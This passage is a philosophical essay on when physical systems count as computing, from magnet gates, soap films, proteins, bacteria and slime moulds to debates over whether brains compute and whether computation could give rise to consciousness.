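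Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the deciding facts are "straightforwardly causal". They are facts about which signals reach the gate and what happens as a result, and we can state them without mentioning representation. She seems to be right, since the description of the two set-ups above mentions only pushes and movements. But her reply also means that the gate alone does not fix its mathematical contents, so a theorist can assign them only after finding out how the gate is connected.

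The wiring still leaves some choice about which function the gate computes. In the first set-up, the arm moves only if both sensors are pressed, which means it stays still if either sensor is not pressed. If pressing and moving count as 1, the gate computes AND. If not pressing and staying still count as 1, it computes OR. Nothing about the sensors or the arm makes one description better than the other, and it is hard to see how the meaning of the magnets' states could.

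### Leaving the labels out

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, sets aside the question of whether the device is an AND gate or an OR gate. He holds that the physical table, with its voltages or its ups and downs, fully determines which computation a device performs. On his view, we can add logical labels afterwards, but two physically identical devices compute the same thing whatever the labels are.

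The drawback is that devices that seem to do the same job may compute different things. Fresco and colleagues object that an AND gate made of water pipes would not compute the same function as an electrical one, and that two electrical gates working at different voltages would not compute the same function as each other. Dewhurst admits that his argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two devices ever perform the same computation. He suggests that experts can decide which physical differences matter, as specialists do when they compare two hearts.

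Shagrir discusses a better repair by another philosopher, Dimitri Coelho Mollo, who keeps the pattern in the table and leaves out the physical quantities, so that magnets, pipes and transistors with the same pattern compute the same thing. Shagrir still objects that a gate with three levels and a gate with two would count as performing different computations even if both served as AND gates in adding machines. Coelho Mollo accepts this consequence because the device with three levels can do more. Counting them as different is reasonable for an engineer choosing parts but would be awkward for a scientist who wants to say that two animals add in the same way.

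### What the device is connected to

Piccinini also rejects meaning as the deciding factor. In *Computation without Representation* (2008), he argues that a system's functional properties fix its computational states. Unlike Dewhurst, he thinks these properties can include how a device interacts with its surroundings. A laptop might do this through its keyboard and display, and a brain through the sense organs and muscles.

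Shagrir tests this by connecting the three-level gate to an arm. If only a high output moves the arm, that supports interpreting the gate as AND. But suppose a closer look shows the arm moving a little at the middle level and a lot at the high one. Whether the gate computes AND or OR then depends on whether we count the small movement as moving. Looking beyond the arm may not help, since a large movement might reach all the apples and a small one only the small apples. In his 2022 book, Shagrir wrote that he knew of nobody who had shown how the wider surroundings could settle such cases without appealing to meaning.

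Fresco, Artiga and Wolf have since proposed, in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, that when a device's immediate connections do not determine what it computes, its function in its wider environment does. Their solution does not appeal to representation. If the arm's job is to pick fruit and small movements never pick any, small movements do not count. Shagrir's book also contains an argument that would apply to this solution. He argues that if a device's function and the meaning of its states implied different computations, scientists explaining how it tells apples from oranges would go by the meaning. The solution seems to handle the fruit-picking arm, but it works only if the device has a job.

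### A film that represents nothing

The film that forms in a sink of dishes is not used for anything, and its pegs do not stand for towns. Shagrir holds that it does not compute, just as a rock or a hurricane does not, though he allows that any physical system could compute in the right circumstances. On his view, the engineer's film can compute because its lines stand for roads and are laid out as the shortest roads would be. Horsman and colleagues reach a similar verdict, but they rule out the film in the sink because it has no user, rather than because it has no meaning.

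Egan's account is more permissive, at least in principle. With three thin pegs, the junction's position depends only on where the pegs are, so a function from peg positions to junction position correctly describes the film. The film would then represent numbers in her weak sense. But she uses such descriptions to explain a capacity, such as detecting edges, and a film in a sink has no capacity that anyone wants to explain.

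Dewhurst's account is the least favorable to the film. It requires a computer to contain digits, discrete units that its processors turn into other units. He uses this requirement to exclude Searle's wall. A film's junction can lie anywhere between the pegs, so by this standard the film does not compute even on the engineer's desk.

If a system's surroundings determine which function it computes, then what the engineer's film computes depends on what he measures. He measures its total length, but someone else might want the position of the junction, and a child looks at the colours, which depend on the film's thickness. The film in the sink has an equally definite shape, but nothing measures it, so nothing makes one of its properties the output.

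### How much the physics leaves open

Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, describe cases in which a system could be computing any of several functions and there is no fact about which one it is. The three magnets don't support the conclusion that computation is only a way of describing things, because the physics rules out so many functions.

Suppose an observer can label each magnet separately, so that up can mean 1 on x and 0 on y. There are eight ways to label the magnets, and they produce only eight of the 16 possible truth tables with two inputs and one output. No labelling makes z the XOR of x and y, or a copy of x. Putnam's rock could take any sequence of labels because he chose a new label for each moment. When each direction of each magnet has one fixed label, the couplings and fields limit the system to these eight functions, and the labelling determines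 which one it computes.

The physics leaves open which function a settling system computes, but this shows only that the physical description is less specific than a named function. Whether a road between two villages goes uphill or downhill depends on which way we walk, but its steepness does not. Similarly, Curtis-Trudel holds that a system has a single computational identity once we fix a labelling scheme.

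This does limit what someone can mean by saying that a system computes a particular function. The circuit that returned 22 for 12 and 10 also returned 9 for 3 and 5 under another reading, and only the first is addition. Saying that the circuit adds is therefore a claim about how to read it as well as how it settles. Fresco and colleagues warn scientists who find such a system in an animal not to stop at "it computes AND or OR", which is less informative than either answer alone. They recommend examining the neighbouring structures, because these may show which function explains the animal's behaviour.

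## Do living things compute when their parts settle?

The parts of living things have functions, which gives philosophers another way to tell systems that compute from systems that only settle. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it fails to do so. On the mechanistic account, developed mainly by Piccinini, a system computes when its function is to process states according to a rule. That function can come from an engineer's design or from evolution.

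According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a system computes only if it is a mechanism, an organised set of parts that each have a function. Its states must also be medium-flexible, meaning that the rule the system follows depends only on differences that many materials could supply. A stomach is a mechanism with a function, but nothing can replace the food, so digestion is not computation. An AND gate needs only two states that affect the next gate differently, so it can be built from magnets, water pipes or transistors.

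This account explains miscomputation, a computing system's failure to produce the output that its computation requires. Suppose an engineer runs the three-magnet gate at T = 1 with both inputs at 1. Heat leaves z at 0 about 27% of the time. On the mechanistic account, those results are errors because the engineer built the gate to compute AND. If a fitting description were enough for computing, the gate would instead have correctly computed something other than AND in those cases. The magnets obey the same physics whether z ends up at 1 or 0, and only the gate's function of computing AND makes 0 an error.

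A soap film that forms in a sink may settle into a long network or leave out a peg, but this is not a failure, because its job was never to find a short one. On this account, it therefore does not compute. The engineer's film does have that job, and it fails if it gives him more road than he needs. It is also medium-flexible, since he could use strings instead. He could tie three together, pass them through holes in a table and hang equal weights from the ends. The knot would settle where the three pulls balance, which is the same point where the film's junction forms.

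Philosophers disagree about where natural functions come from. On one view, a part's function is whatever its ancestors did that led natural selection to preserve them. Corey Maley and Piccinini have argued that a function is instead a stable contribution to an organism's goals, such as survival. A new mutation that happens to help a cell may have a function on the second view but not the first, while three magnetic grains in a lava flow have no function on either.

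### A chain that folds itself

Proteins settle towards low free energy, which is not quite the same as low energy. Heat keeps a chain moving between shapes, and there are far more loose shapes than compact ones. The thermodynamic free energy of a group of shapes with the same energy is that energy minus the temperature times the logarithm of the number of shapes. A large group can therefore have lower free energy than a small one, even if each of its shapes has more energy.

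A simplified model that Ken Dill introduced in 1985 shows how this works. The protein is a string of beads on a grid. Some beads repel water, and the energy falls by 1 whenever two of these sit side by side without being neighbours along the chain. A chain of four beads on a flat grid, with a water-repelling bead at each end, has nine possible shapes if its first link stays fixed. Two of them, mirror images of each other, are U-shaped and bring the ends together, so they have an energy of −1, while the other seven have an energy of 0. At T = 0.25 the chain spends 94% of its time in a U. At T = 1 it spends only 44%, because the other seven shapes together now have the lower free energy. Real proteins also unfold when they get hot, as those in egg white do when it cooks.

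In the early 1960s Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues unfolded an enzyme with chemicals, removed the chemicals and found that the chains refolded and worked again. He concluded that a protein's amino acid sequence determines its shape, which is the one with the lowest free energy. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a chain could not find that shape by trying every possible one. If each of 100 amino acids can take three positions, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes. At ten trillion shapes a second, a full search would take more than 10²⁷ years, but many proteins fold in less than a second.

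The puzzle disappears if the chain doesn't search blindly. A lock with 100 three-way dials is practically impossible to open by trial and error if you get no feedback until every dial is right, but easy if each dial clicks in its correct position. In a protein, pieces of the correct shape usually lower the free energy as they form, so the chain tends to keep them while the rest folds.

Not every protein sequence is easy to fold. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the lowest-energy shape in Dill's model is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid, and another group proved the same for a two-dimensional grid. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and evolution favoured chains that fold reliably, as Aaronson argued. Cells therefore don't need a general method for solving hard folding problems, because they inherited sequences that are easy to fold.

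Prions are an exception. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes healthy copies of the same protein refold into its own shape, and in people it causes Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. Both forms have the same amino acids in the same order. Laboratory work suggests that the diseased form has the lower free energy and that a high barrier keeps the healthy form from converting to it. If so, the healthy protein is stuck in a local minimum, and the brain stays well only as long as the protein stays there. The soap film missed the answer when it got stuck, but for this protein the lowest-energy state is the wrong one because the organism needs the healthy form.

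On the mechanistic account, a folding protein takes its shape without computing it. Folding has an input (the sequence), an output (the shape) and a clear sense in which it can go wrong, so it passes the test that the film in the sink failed. But it fails on medium-flexibility. An enzyme works by holding other molecules in a pocket with a particular shape and particular electric charges, so the cell needs the pocket itself. A program that predicts the shape from the sequence produces only a description, which a cell could not use to digest anything.

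Protein chains that start out in different loose shapes fold into the same shape, much as soap films between three pegs do, so the sequence alone determines the result. Someone who accepts the robust mapping account, which requires only the right match between physical and computational states, might well count folding as a computation for that reason. They would then also have to count the settling of the soap film in the sink as a computation.

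### Codes and signals inside a cell

The step before folding looks more like computing. Cells build proteins by reading DNA in groups of three bases, and each of the 64 possible triplets stands for an amino acid or for "stop". Horsman, Kendon and colleagues (2017), in *Abstraction and Representation in Living Organisms*, argue that this code is arbitrary in much the same way as an engineer's choice of voltages. Six triplets stand for the amino acid leucine. The triplet TGA means "stop" in most organisms but stands for tryptophan in vertebrate mitochondria, the small bodies that supply cells with energy. In principle, someone could replace all the adapter molecules that pair triplets with amino acids, rewrite the DNA to match, and get the same proteins.

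Horsman and colleagues treat an arbitrary choice of carrier as a sign of representation, because a process that depends on what something stands for could use other carriers. Photosynthesis fails this test. When light hits a leaf, the energy travels through a cluster of molecules to a reaction centre, and it travels so efficiently that some physicists thought the leaf was computing the shortest path. Horsman and colleagues answer that the process exists to deliver energy. Other carriers might be possible, but each would have to bring the energy itself, and nothing in the leaf stands for a path. The same reasoning applies to protein folding, where many different sequences fold into nearly the same shape, but each has to produce the shape itself.

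Their best example of an organism that represents things for itself is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards food. When receptors on its surface detect falling nutrient levels, a protein called CheA attaches a phosphate group to another, CheY. The altered CheY drifts across the cell and binds to the motor that turns the bacterium's tail. If enough binds, the motor reverses and the cell tumbles, then swims in a random new direction. CheA also switches on a slower protein that makes the receptors less sensitive. This gives the cell a rough memory of recent conditions, so it can respond to whether food is getting scarcer rather than to how much there is.

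CheY does not have to signal tumbling. In *Bacillus subtilis*, a distant relative, CheY carrying a phosphate promotes smooth swimming instead. *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* has extra receptors that monitor nutrients inside the cell, so its response also depends on how well fed it is. On this view, the bacterium needs no outside user because it contains both the signal and the motor that responds to it.

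It is less clear whether this is computing or only signalling. Horsman and colleagues leave open how much processing a signal needs before it counts as a computation. *The representational entity in physical computing* (Stepney and Kendon, 2020) presents the bacterium as doing intrinsic computing without a brain. Fletcher doubts that anything unable to understand an abstract problem can compute for itself. The mechanistic account does not require understanding, and the bacterium fits it well. Mutants that lack CheY can hardly tumble, which is a malfunction because the system's job is to respond to signals.

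The cell also settles, though not into a minimum-energy state. If the nutrient level jumps and then stays constant, the receptors gradually readjust until the cell tumbles about as often as before, and the cell has to burn fuel to make this happen. Witte would count this recovery as computing without appealing to codes, because she holds that cells respond to disturbance without encoded instructions. She gives life no special status, and allows that non-living systems may compute briefly or locally by the same standard.

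### A slime mould in a maze

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell made up of a web of tubes that pump fluid back and forth. In *Intelligence* (2000), Toshiyuki Nakagaki and two colleagues report that it can find the shortest route through a maze. They cut the maze out of plastic film, laid it on damp jelly and let pieces of the mould grow and merge until they filled the corridors. Then they put food at two points. The mould withdrew from the dead ends and, after several hours, left one thick tube between the food sources.

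The maze offered a choice of route in two places. In one, the routes were 33 and 41 millimetres long, and the mould always kept the shorter. In the other, they were 44 and 45 millimetres long, and it used both about equally often. So the mould reliably picks the shorter route only when the difference in length is large enough.

Tero, Takagi and colleagues (2010) tried a harder problem in *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design*. In an arena 17 centimetres wide, they placed 36 pieces of food in the positions of cities around Tokyo and a small mould at Tokyo itself. The mould spread over most of the area and then thinned out into a network of tubes. In some runs they lit the areas that stood for mountains and water, because the mould avoids bright light.

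They compared 21 of these networks with the real railway, measuring both against the shortest set of direct links that joins all the cities. The railway was about 1.8 times as long as this shortest network, and the mould's networks averaged 1.75 times. For both the railway and the mould, the typical distance between two cities along the links was 0.85 times that in the shortest network. The railway was sturdier, as breaking a single link would cut off part of it in 4% of cases, compared with 14% for the moulds grown under light and 20% for the others.

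Tero and colleagues also proposed a mechanism. In their model, a tube's conductivity, D, is how easily fluid passes through it. D changes at a rate of f(Q) − D, where Q is the flow and f rises with it, so tubes with high flow widen and tubes with low flow shrink. Suppose two equally wide tubes, 33 and 41 millimetres long, join the same two pieces of food. The same pressure difference drives fluid through both, so the shorter tube carries 55% of the flow. In the simplest case, where f(Q) = Q, the shorter tube becomes wider than the longer one and carries a growing share of the flow until the longer one disappears. No part of the mould has to compare the two lengths. In the railway model, f levels off at high flows, so alternative routes can survive.

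Horsman and colleagues include slime moulds in their warning about devices that people can describe but not explain. As with the liquid crystal display, nobody can be sure that a mould's success on a small problem will carry over to a large one.

The flow model partly answers this objection by proposing a mechanism, but it doesn't let anyone predict which network a given mould will form. Tero and colleagues got a range of networks from repeated runs. *Physarum machines imitating a Roman road network*, which treats living mould as a computer, acknowledges that the mould's behaviour is hard to repeat and predict, and uses a computer model of moving particles to help analyse its networks. A planner could also adjust the flow model to favour shorter or sturdier networks, and one setting produced a network with more fault tolerance for its length than either the railway or the mould's network.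 For the planner, a laptop running the model is a better and much faster computer than the mould.

The mould might still compute for itself. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould cognition, compares the way a mould explores and then trims its network to path planning in autonomous machines, and classes this behaviour as navigation. It also notes that nobody has tested whether a mould gets better at a maze it has already solved. As with photosynthesis, the difficulty is that a short tube is useful to the mould because it carries food, not because it stands for a short route. But the flow through a tube also triggers its widening. The case for computing would be stronger if the mould's chemistry responded to flow as a sign of something else, and the maze experiment does not show whether it does.

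### A compass that settles

The evidence that animals use settling is clearer in brains. Horsman and colleagues accept that a brain could be its own computational entity if some of its parts use others to represent things, and fruit flies seem to have a circuit of this kind. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded from a ring of neurons in the brains of flies walking on a ball. One patch of the ring was active at a time, and this patch moved around the ring as the fly turned. In the dark, it stayed in place while the fly stood still.

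Theorists had long proposed that a ring like this could work much as Hopfield's network does. Neighbouring neurons excite one another and distant ones suppress one another, so the activity settles into a single patch. The patch can settle anywhere on the ring, and its position records the fly's heading. The position that represents a given direction differs from fly to fly, so the code is arbitrary in the sense that matters to Horsman and colleagues. The rest of the brain also uses this code. Jonathan Green, Gaby Maimon and their colleagues reported in 2019 that when they shifted the patch artificially, flies turned in a way that brought it back.

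The neurons burn fuel to keep the patch going, but that doesn't count against calling this settling computation, since laptops burn fuel as well.

### Is "the brain computes" literally true?

Kirchhoff thinks all this evidence concerns models, not brains. In his book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), he argues that neuroscientists' computational models can be useful but rest on assumptions that are true of nothing real, like the frictionless planes in physics textbooks. In *Intro to Michael Kirchhoff's: The Idealized Mind*, he concludes that the brain "does not literally compute" and that neurons do not literally send messages.

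Kirchhoff's main example is Marr's theory of how the eye finds edges. Take a row of six brightness readings: 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. For each of the four inner readings, add its two neighbours and subtract twice the reading itself. This gives 0, 40, −40 and 0, and the edge lies where the results change from positive to negative. Marr's formula, called the Laplacian of a Gaussian, does the same for a whole image after blurring it slightly to remove specks. Kirchhoff points out in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* that the formula treats the image as continuous and free of noise, and adds up contributions over an infinite area. Neurons can do none of this. He compares the formula to the ideal gas law, which assumes that gas molecules exert no forces on one another. Physicists use that law without believing the assumption is true of real gases.

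Egan replies that an idealised model can be approximately true, and that readers have to know which of its features are meant to describe the world. The colours on a map, for example, may show height or political boundaries, or they may just make the map easier to read. She also thinks that if noise and idealisation mean brains don't compute, as Kirchhoff argues, then there are no physical computers, because laptops are noisy too.

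In *Comments on The Idealized Mind*, Maley raises the same worry and extends it, using the example of a branching electrical circuit. The total current is the sum of the currents in the branches, but summing is an operation on numbers. If idealisations are never literally true, he asks, is the total current not really the sum? He also agrees with Kirchhoff that modelling a system on a computer is different from saying that it computes. Astrophysicists only model galaxies, but computational neuroscientists both model brains and say that brains compute, and the two are easy to confuse.

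In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, Kirchhoff says that a computer cannot carry out Marr's formula exactly but can approximate it to any precision we choose, so it doesn't follow that nothing physical computes. He claims only that we have no evidence that nervous systems do, which is weaker than his flat statement that the brain does not compute. When Egan asked him in the comments whether a calculator adds, he answered that it does so only under an interpretation, which he thinks is not enough to make it true that the device adds. Egan asked what more there could be than a causal organisation that fits the function, since "we can't somehow force the mathematics into the world".

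Egan is more convincing on this point. The arithmetic on the six readings involves no infinities, and a patch of retina could do it roughly, just as a laptop does it precisely. If approximation is good enough for the laptop, idealisation alone can't disqualify the retina. Kirchhoff's case is stronger when he demands evidence about neurons themselves. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, likewise argues that the literal claim deserves to be taken seriously, but that it remains a matter of perspective without empirical criteria. The experiments on flies are a start, because they tested what the animal does when its compass changes as well as whether a model fits the recordings.

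### Two kinds of free energy

The most ambitious claim that living things compute by settling is the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s. It concerns variational free energy, a quantity from statistics, not the thermodynamic free energy that falls when a protein folds.

Suppose an animal hears a rustle that must come from either a cat or the wind. Before the sound, the chance of a cat was 0.1. A cat would make such a rustle with probability 0.9, and the wind with probability 0.2. The chance of "cat and rustle" is therefore 0.09, and the chance of "wind and rustle" is 0.18. Given the rustle, the chance of a cat is 0.09 out of 0.27, or one third.

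The variational free energy measures how bad a guess is. If q is the probability that the guess gives to each cause, then

F = Σ q(cause) × [ln q(cause) − ln p(cause and rustle)]

F is 1.46 for a guess that keeps the chance of a cat at 0.1, and 2.01 for a guess of 0.9. It is lowest, at 1.31, for a guess of one third, which is the correct probability. Anything that lowers F as far as possible therefore ends up with the correct probabilities, which is why people describe minimising F as inference. An animal can also reduce F by acting to change what it senses, for example by moving to a place where unexpected rustles are rare.

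F is called a free energy because it has the same form as free energy in thermodynamics. If we call −ln p(cause and rustle) the energy of a cause and set the temperature to 1, F is the average energy minus the entropy, which measures how spread out the guess is. An engineer could build a magnet with an energy of 2.41 when it points up, for "cat", and 1.71 when it points down, for "wind". At T = 1, it would point up a third of the time. Cooling off and working out the odds are one process in that magnet, and a thermodynamic computer uses this to compute.

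Nobody has arranged a brain's energies in that way. Thermodynamic free energy, measured in joules, limits how much work a system can do. Variational free energy is a number without units that depends on a set of probabilities. It can fall while a neuron's store of chemical energy rises or falls, so the two free energies can even change in opposite directions. A living body has to eat to keep its thermodynamic free energy well above the minimum, because a body at the minimum would be dead.

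### Inference, or "as if"?

Friston's principle is meant to cover much more than brains. He argues that any system that stays distinct from its surroundings has a boundary, which he calls a Markov blanket, and that the outside affects the inside only through this boundary. The system's inner states will then look as if they were minimising variational free energy, and so inferring what lies outside.

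Some readers think that brains, at least, literally perform inference rather than just behaving as if they do. Alex Kiefer argued this for perception in 2017. Such inference could work through predictive coding, in which higher areas of the brain send predictions to lower ones, the lower areas send back the errors, and the activity settles as the errors shrink. On this reading, particular neural states represent the animal's guesses, and experiments could refute that claim.

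Others think the principle describes how scientists model organisms. Jelle Bruineberg, Krzysztof Dołęga, Joe Dewhurst and Manuel Baltieri distinguish a boundary in a statistical model from a physical boundary such as a cell membrane. They argue that writers on the principle move from the first to the second without justification. Thomas van Es similarly warns that our being able to model an organism doesn't show that the organism has a model of its world. Kirchhoff, who has written about Markov blankets with Friston, rejects both extremes. With Julian Kiverstein and Ian Robertson, he has argued that a principle can be approximately true of living things even if none of them literally carries out the mathematics.

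The "as if" reading is hard to avoid for simple systems, because the mathematics of inference fits so many of them. The third magnet in the AND gate tends to point up when the other two do, so we can describe it as inferring their directions. We could describe three grains in a lava flow the same way, and just as correctly. If fitting the mathematics were enough for literal inference, we would also have to accept that the cooling magnet multiplies.

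The mechanistic account suggests what further evidence to look for, because inference that has a function can fail to perform it. If the animal's experience warrants a one-third chance of a cat but its guess settles at 0.9, something has gone wrong inside the animal. If its guess settles at one third and there turns out to be a cat, the inference was sound and the animal was unlucky. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to find the neural activity that represents the "one third" and show that the rest of the brain acts on it, as they have begun to do for a fly's heading.

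## What does each answer imply for minds and consciousness?

Computational functionalism holds that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computation. If it is true, a theory of which physical systems compute is part of a theory of which things have minds. A functionalist who loosens or tightens her definition of computing may therefore have to count many more or many fewer things as conscious.

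Hilary Putnam did more than anyone to establish the view in the 1960s. As Bishop and Nasuto recount, he pointed out that very different machines can run the same program and very different animals can be in the same psychological state, such as pain. He thought the best explanation was that pain is something like a state in a program. In 1988 he used his theorem about rocks to attack this earlier view. He concluded that any system with the right responses would carry out every program that produces them, so functionalism would collapse into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of how one responds.

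### A mind in a pail of water

If a system computes whenever a computational description fits it, and the right computation is enough for a mind, then Hinckfuss's pail of water has a mind while its molecules happen to match a human's program, and it feels whatever the human would feel. William Lycan, who published the example in 1981, answered that the parts of a mind must have functions. Nothing in the pail has a function, so on his version of functionalism the pail feels nothing.

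In his "Dancing with Pixies" argument, Bishop supposes that a robot feels pain because of the program it runs, and that someone records every state it goes through in one minute. Putnam's method can always pair those states, one by one, with the states of a rock during the same minute. If going through the right computational states is enough for pain, the rock is in pain too. The method works for any program, so the rock would also have every other experience that a program could produce, and so would every pebble and cloud. Bishop thinks this is absurd and concludes that no computation is enough for experience.

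The usual reply is that the rock would not have followed the program if the inputs had been different. Bishop responds that the robot never uses most of its instructions during the minute in question, so an engineer can delete the unused ones, one at a time, without changing anything that happens inside it. In the end, the robot can only play through one fixed sequence, much like the rock. If the first robot is in pain and the last is not, the pain disappeared at some point during the deletions, even though nothing that happened inside the robot changed.

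Tim Maudlin argued in the opposite direction in 1989. He imagined a machine called Olympia that only replays one run of a program, then imagined adding machinery that would take over if the input were different. The added machinery never moves during the actual run, so it is hard to see how it could produce an experience.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) reply that what a system would have done with other inputs matters only if the parts responsible for it are also active during the actual run. The three-magnet AND gate passes this test, but Olympia's attachment does not. When x and y are both 1, their couplings hold z up, and the same couplings would let z fall if x changed to 0. If someone cut them, z would fall at once, because pointing up adds 3 units of energy. If z were glued in place, cutting the couplings would have no effect.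 The working gate and the glued gate therefore differ in what is holding z up now, as well as in what would happen with other inputs.

This reply works well for systems that settle, because nobody can remove a magnet's response to other inputs without changing the forces that act on it now. It works less well for ordinary programs, whose unused instructions sit in memory and can be deleted without affecting the run. By Kanai and Ma's test, deleting one of them should make no difference to experience. But deleting them all leaves a recording, which they say lacks the right organisation, and they do not say at what point in the deletions the change happens.

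### A mind that needs a reader

According to Abstraction/Representation theory, a computation needs something to read its result, so a mind made of computation would need a reader too. If that reader were another person, whether a woman had a headache at noon would depend on whether anyone later read the result off her brain, just as the film that settled at noon had computed only if the engineer later measured it.

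Bishop and Nasuto make the difficulty worse with the example of a program that can move the pieces in a game of chess or, when connected to a strip of lamps, control the colours in an artwork. They hold that what the program is doing depends entirely on how people use it. If the program had a mind that consisted in its computation, connecting it to the lamps would change its thoughts from chess to lighting, even though the program itself stayed the same.

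People who think that computing requires a user therefore have two options. They can reject computational functionalism, as Searle does, or they can say that the user is inside the head, which Horsman and colleagues allow. The second option risks a regress, because a user that understood what it read would have a mind of its own and would need another user. Horsman and colleagues avoid this by allowing a user that understands nothing, such as the motor that responds to a signal in a bacterium. Fletcher's version of the theory cannot avoid the regress this way, because it requires the user to be able to understand the abstract problem, and no single circuit in a brain does.

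### Chalmers's defence

If physical facts decide what computes, a rock doesn't have a mind just because somebody can label its states as a computation, and a brain can compute without anyone interpreting its states. Functionalism is then a substantive claim, and Chalmers argues that it is true.

Chalmers separates properties that depend only on how a system's parts affect one another from properties that also depend on what the parts are. He puts minds in the first group and digestion in the second. He takes implementing a computation to mean having the matching pattern of causes and effects, so he concludes that a system that implements the right computation has a mind.

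To argue that the chips would preserve experience, Chalmers asks us to imagine a surgeon who replaces a woman's neurons, one at a time, with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes. If her experience faded, at some stage a tomato would look pale pink to her while she sincerely insisted that it was bright red. In another version, the surgeon leaves part of her visual system in place and installs a spare made of chips, with a switch between the two. If the chips produced blue where the neurons produced red, flicking the switch would change the colour she saw the tomato as, and she would never notice. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that a clear-headed person could be so wrong about her own experience.

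The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that a chip could exactly replace a neuron. Some neurons seem to fire partly to clear waste products, so an exact replacement might need its own metabolism. Chalmers can answer that his argument only needs such a chip to be possible in principle. But a chip that did everything a neuron does might be so much like a living cell that replacing neurons with it would tell us little about whether laptops could be conscious.

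Anderson and Piccinini hold that neural computation, together with the functions of brain parts, can explain cognition, including abilities such as remembering and planning. But they think consciousness probably requires physical qualities that a computational description leaves out. In a passage Kersten quotes, they argue that if experience were purely a matter of structure and causal powers, there would be no experience at all, and yet we have experiences.

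Kersten calls Anderson and Piccinini's dismissal of illusionism "a bit too quick". Illusionists think that experience lacks the special inner qualities many philosophers attribute to it, but they need not deny that people are conscious. Kersten's objection is fair, and functionalists who are not illusionists can also reject Anderson and Piccinini's first step, because they think experience just is the right structure and causal powers. The robust mapping account does not help either side, because it is only about which systems compute, not which of them feel anything.

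### Lerchner's argument

Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that computation depends on consciousness and so cannot produce it. He works at Google DeepMind but writes that the argument is his own, not his employer's.

He starts from the claim that physical quantities such as voltage and chemical concentration vary continuously at the scale of brains and chips. A computation moves between items on a finite list, such as 0 and 1, so something has to divide the continuous range into those items.

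Lerchner's next premise is that physics alone is not enough for computation. He accepts that physical systems settle. A transistor can hold steady at 5 volts and resist small disturbances, which he calls discretisation. But he thinks computation also needs alphabetisation, which means treating all the slightly different states near 5 volts as one symbol from a list chosen beforehand. On this view, a magnet that settles pointing up has reached a stable state, but that state is not a 1 until it is assigned that symbol.

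Lerchner then argues that whatever supplies the list must have experiences. He says the items in a computation stand for concepts, and a creature, which he calls a mapmaker, gets a concept such as red by experiencing many red things and extracting what they have in common. Functionalists think physics gives rise to computation, which gives rise to consciousness. Lerchner thinks physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation. If he is right, making a program more complicated cannot produce an experiencing subject, because there must already be such a subject for there to be a program.

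He applies this to analogue machines too. An analogue clock, he says, is only moving metal until someone takes the angle of its hands to mean three o'clock, and an analogue chip computes only once someone has picked out one of its states as the readout. The same would apply to the soap film. Lerchner allows that a machine might be conscious, but only because of its physical make-up, not its program.

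### Does the mapmaker have to be conscious?

The premise that the mapmaker must have experiences conflicts with Horsman and colleagues' view that a computational entity need not be conscious. The example of cells seems to support their view. Cells treated the six DNA triplets for leucine alike for billions of years before any biologist listed them, and few people think a cell needs experience to do this.

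Lerchner comes close to conceding that computation doesn't require consciousness. To avoid putting a little reader inside the brain, he says that the whole organism is the mapmaker and that its metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states, without anybody choosing them. But bacteria have a metabolism too, so either bacteria have experiences or metabolism can produce discrete states without experience. In the second case, he could still say that computation requires life, but not that it requires consciousness.

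His claim about concepts does not fill the gap. He says that a program that sorts pictures by colour finds only a statistical average and has no concept of red. Even if that is right, it is a claim about what understanding a computation requires. The AND gate does not need a concept of 1 for z to depend on x and y. To draw a conclusion about computing, he has to assume that nothing computes until somebody understands it, which Chalmers, Anderson and Piccinini deny.

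*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* also rejects the premise that physics cannot divide up states. Its defence depends on the difference between grouping states and labelling the groups. For example, the magnet z can lean at many angles. If we group all the angles above the horizontal together, we predict that the next magnet will respond in much the same way to each of them, and an experiment will confirm this. If we instead group the angles by whether z leans east or west, the prediction fails, because each group contains angles that push the next magnet up and angles that push it down. A grouping can therefore be wrong, but calling the upper group 1 or 0 cannot be, because the label doesn't affect what we predict.

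Lerchner's own example is a device that steps through a series of voltages, which could stand for a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* agrees that nothing in the device favours one of these readings, and concludes that no experience could depend on them. But the readings are only different names for a single run, and none of them changes what the device would do if someone disturbed it.

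Those who make this defence accept that it has a limit, because somebody still has to decide where the system ends and which disturbances to consider. Lerchner could say that choosing the disturbances already amounts to choosing an alphabet. The reply is again that such a choice can fail a test, but sometimes more than one choice passes. For example, brain scientists can group neural activity by the firing of single cells or of whole populations, and both groupings may predict something.

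The same issue affects theories that describe brains as settling on beliefs. In 2025 Ruben Laukkonen, Karl Friston and Shamil Chandaria proposed that consciousness requires, among other things, competing guesses that feed a unified model of the world, with the results shared throughout the system. In a machine built to this plan, the voltages would change in the same way whatever we called them, but it is less clear whether the "beliefs" belong to the machine or are a convenience for the modeller. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* treats this as an open empirical question, to be answered by disturbing the machine and seeing which description best predicts the effects.

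Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner as part of a wider complaint, which Kirchhoff also makes about models of the brain, that people mistake the map for the territory. They grant that voltages affect one another whether or not anyone is looking. But they argue that "the right organisation" is an abstract type that many systems could share, so an observer still has to decide which systems belong to it. The same reasoning would apply to metabolism, which they think consciousness depends on. Metabolism is also a type, shared by bacteria and whales although they are made of different molecules. If defining a type made it depend on the observer, metabolism would depend on the observer too. They answer that a conscious system must be the relevant physical process, not a model of it. But no two brains are physically identical, so they also have to say which differences matter.

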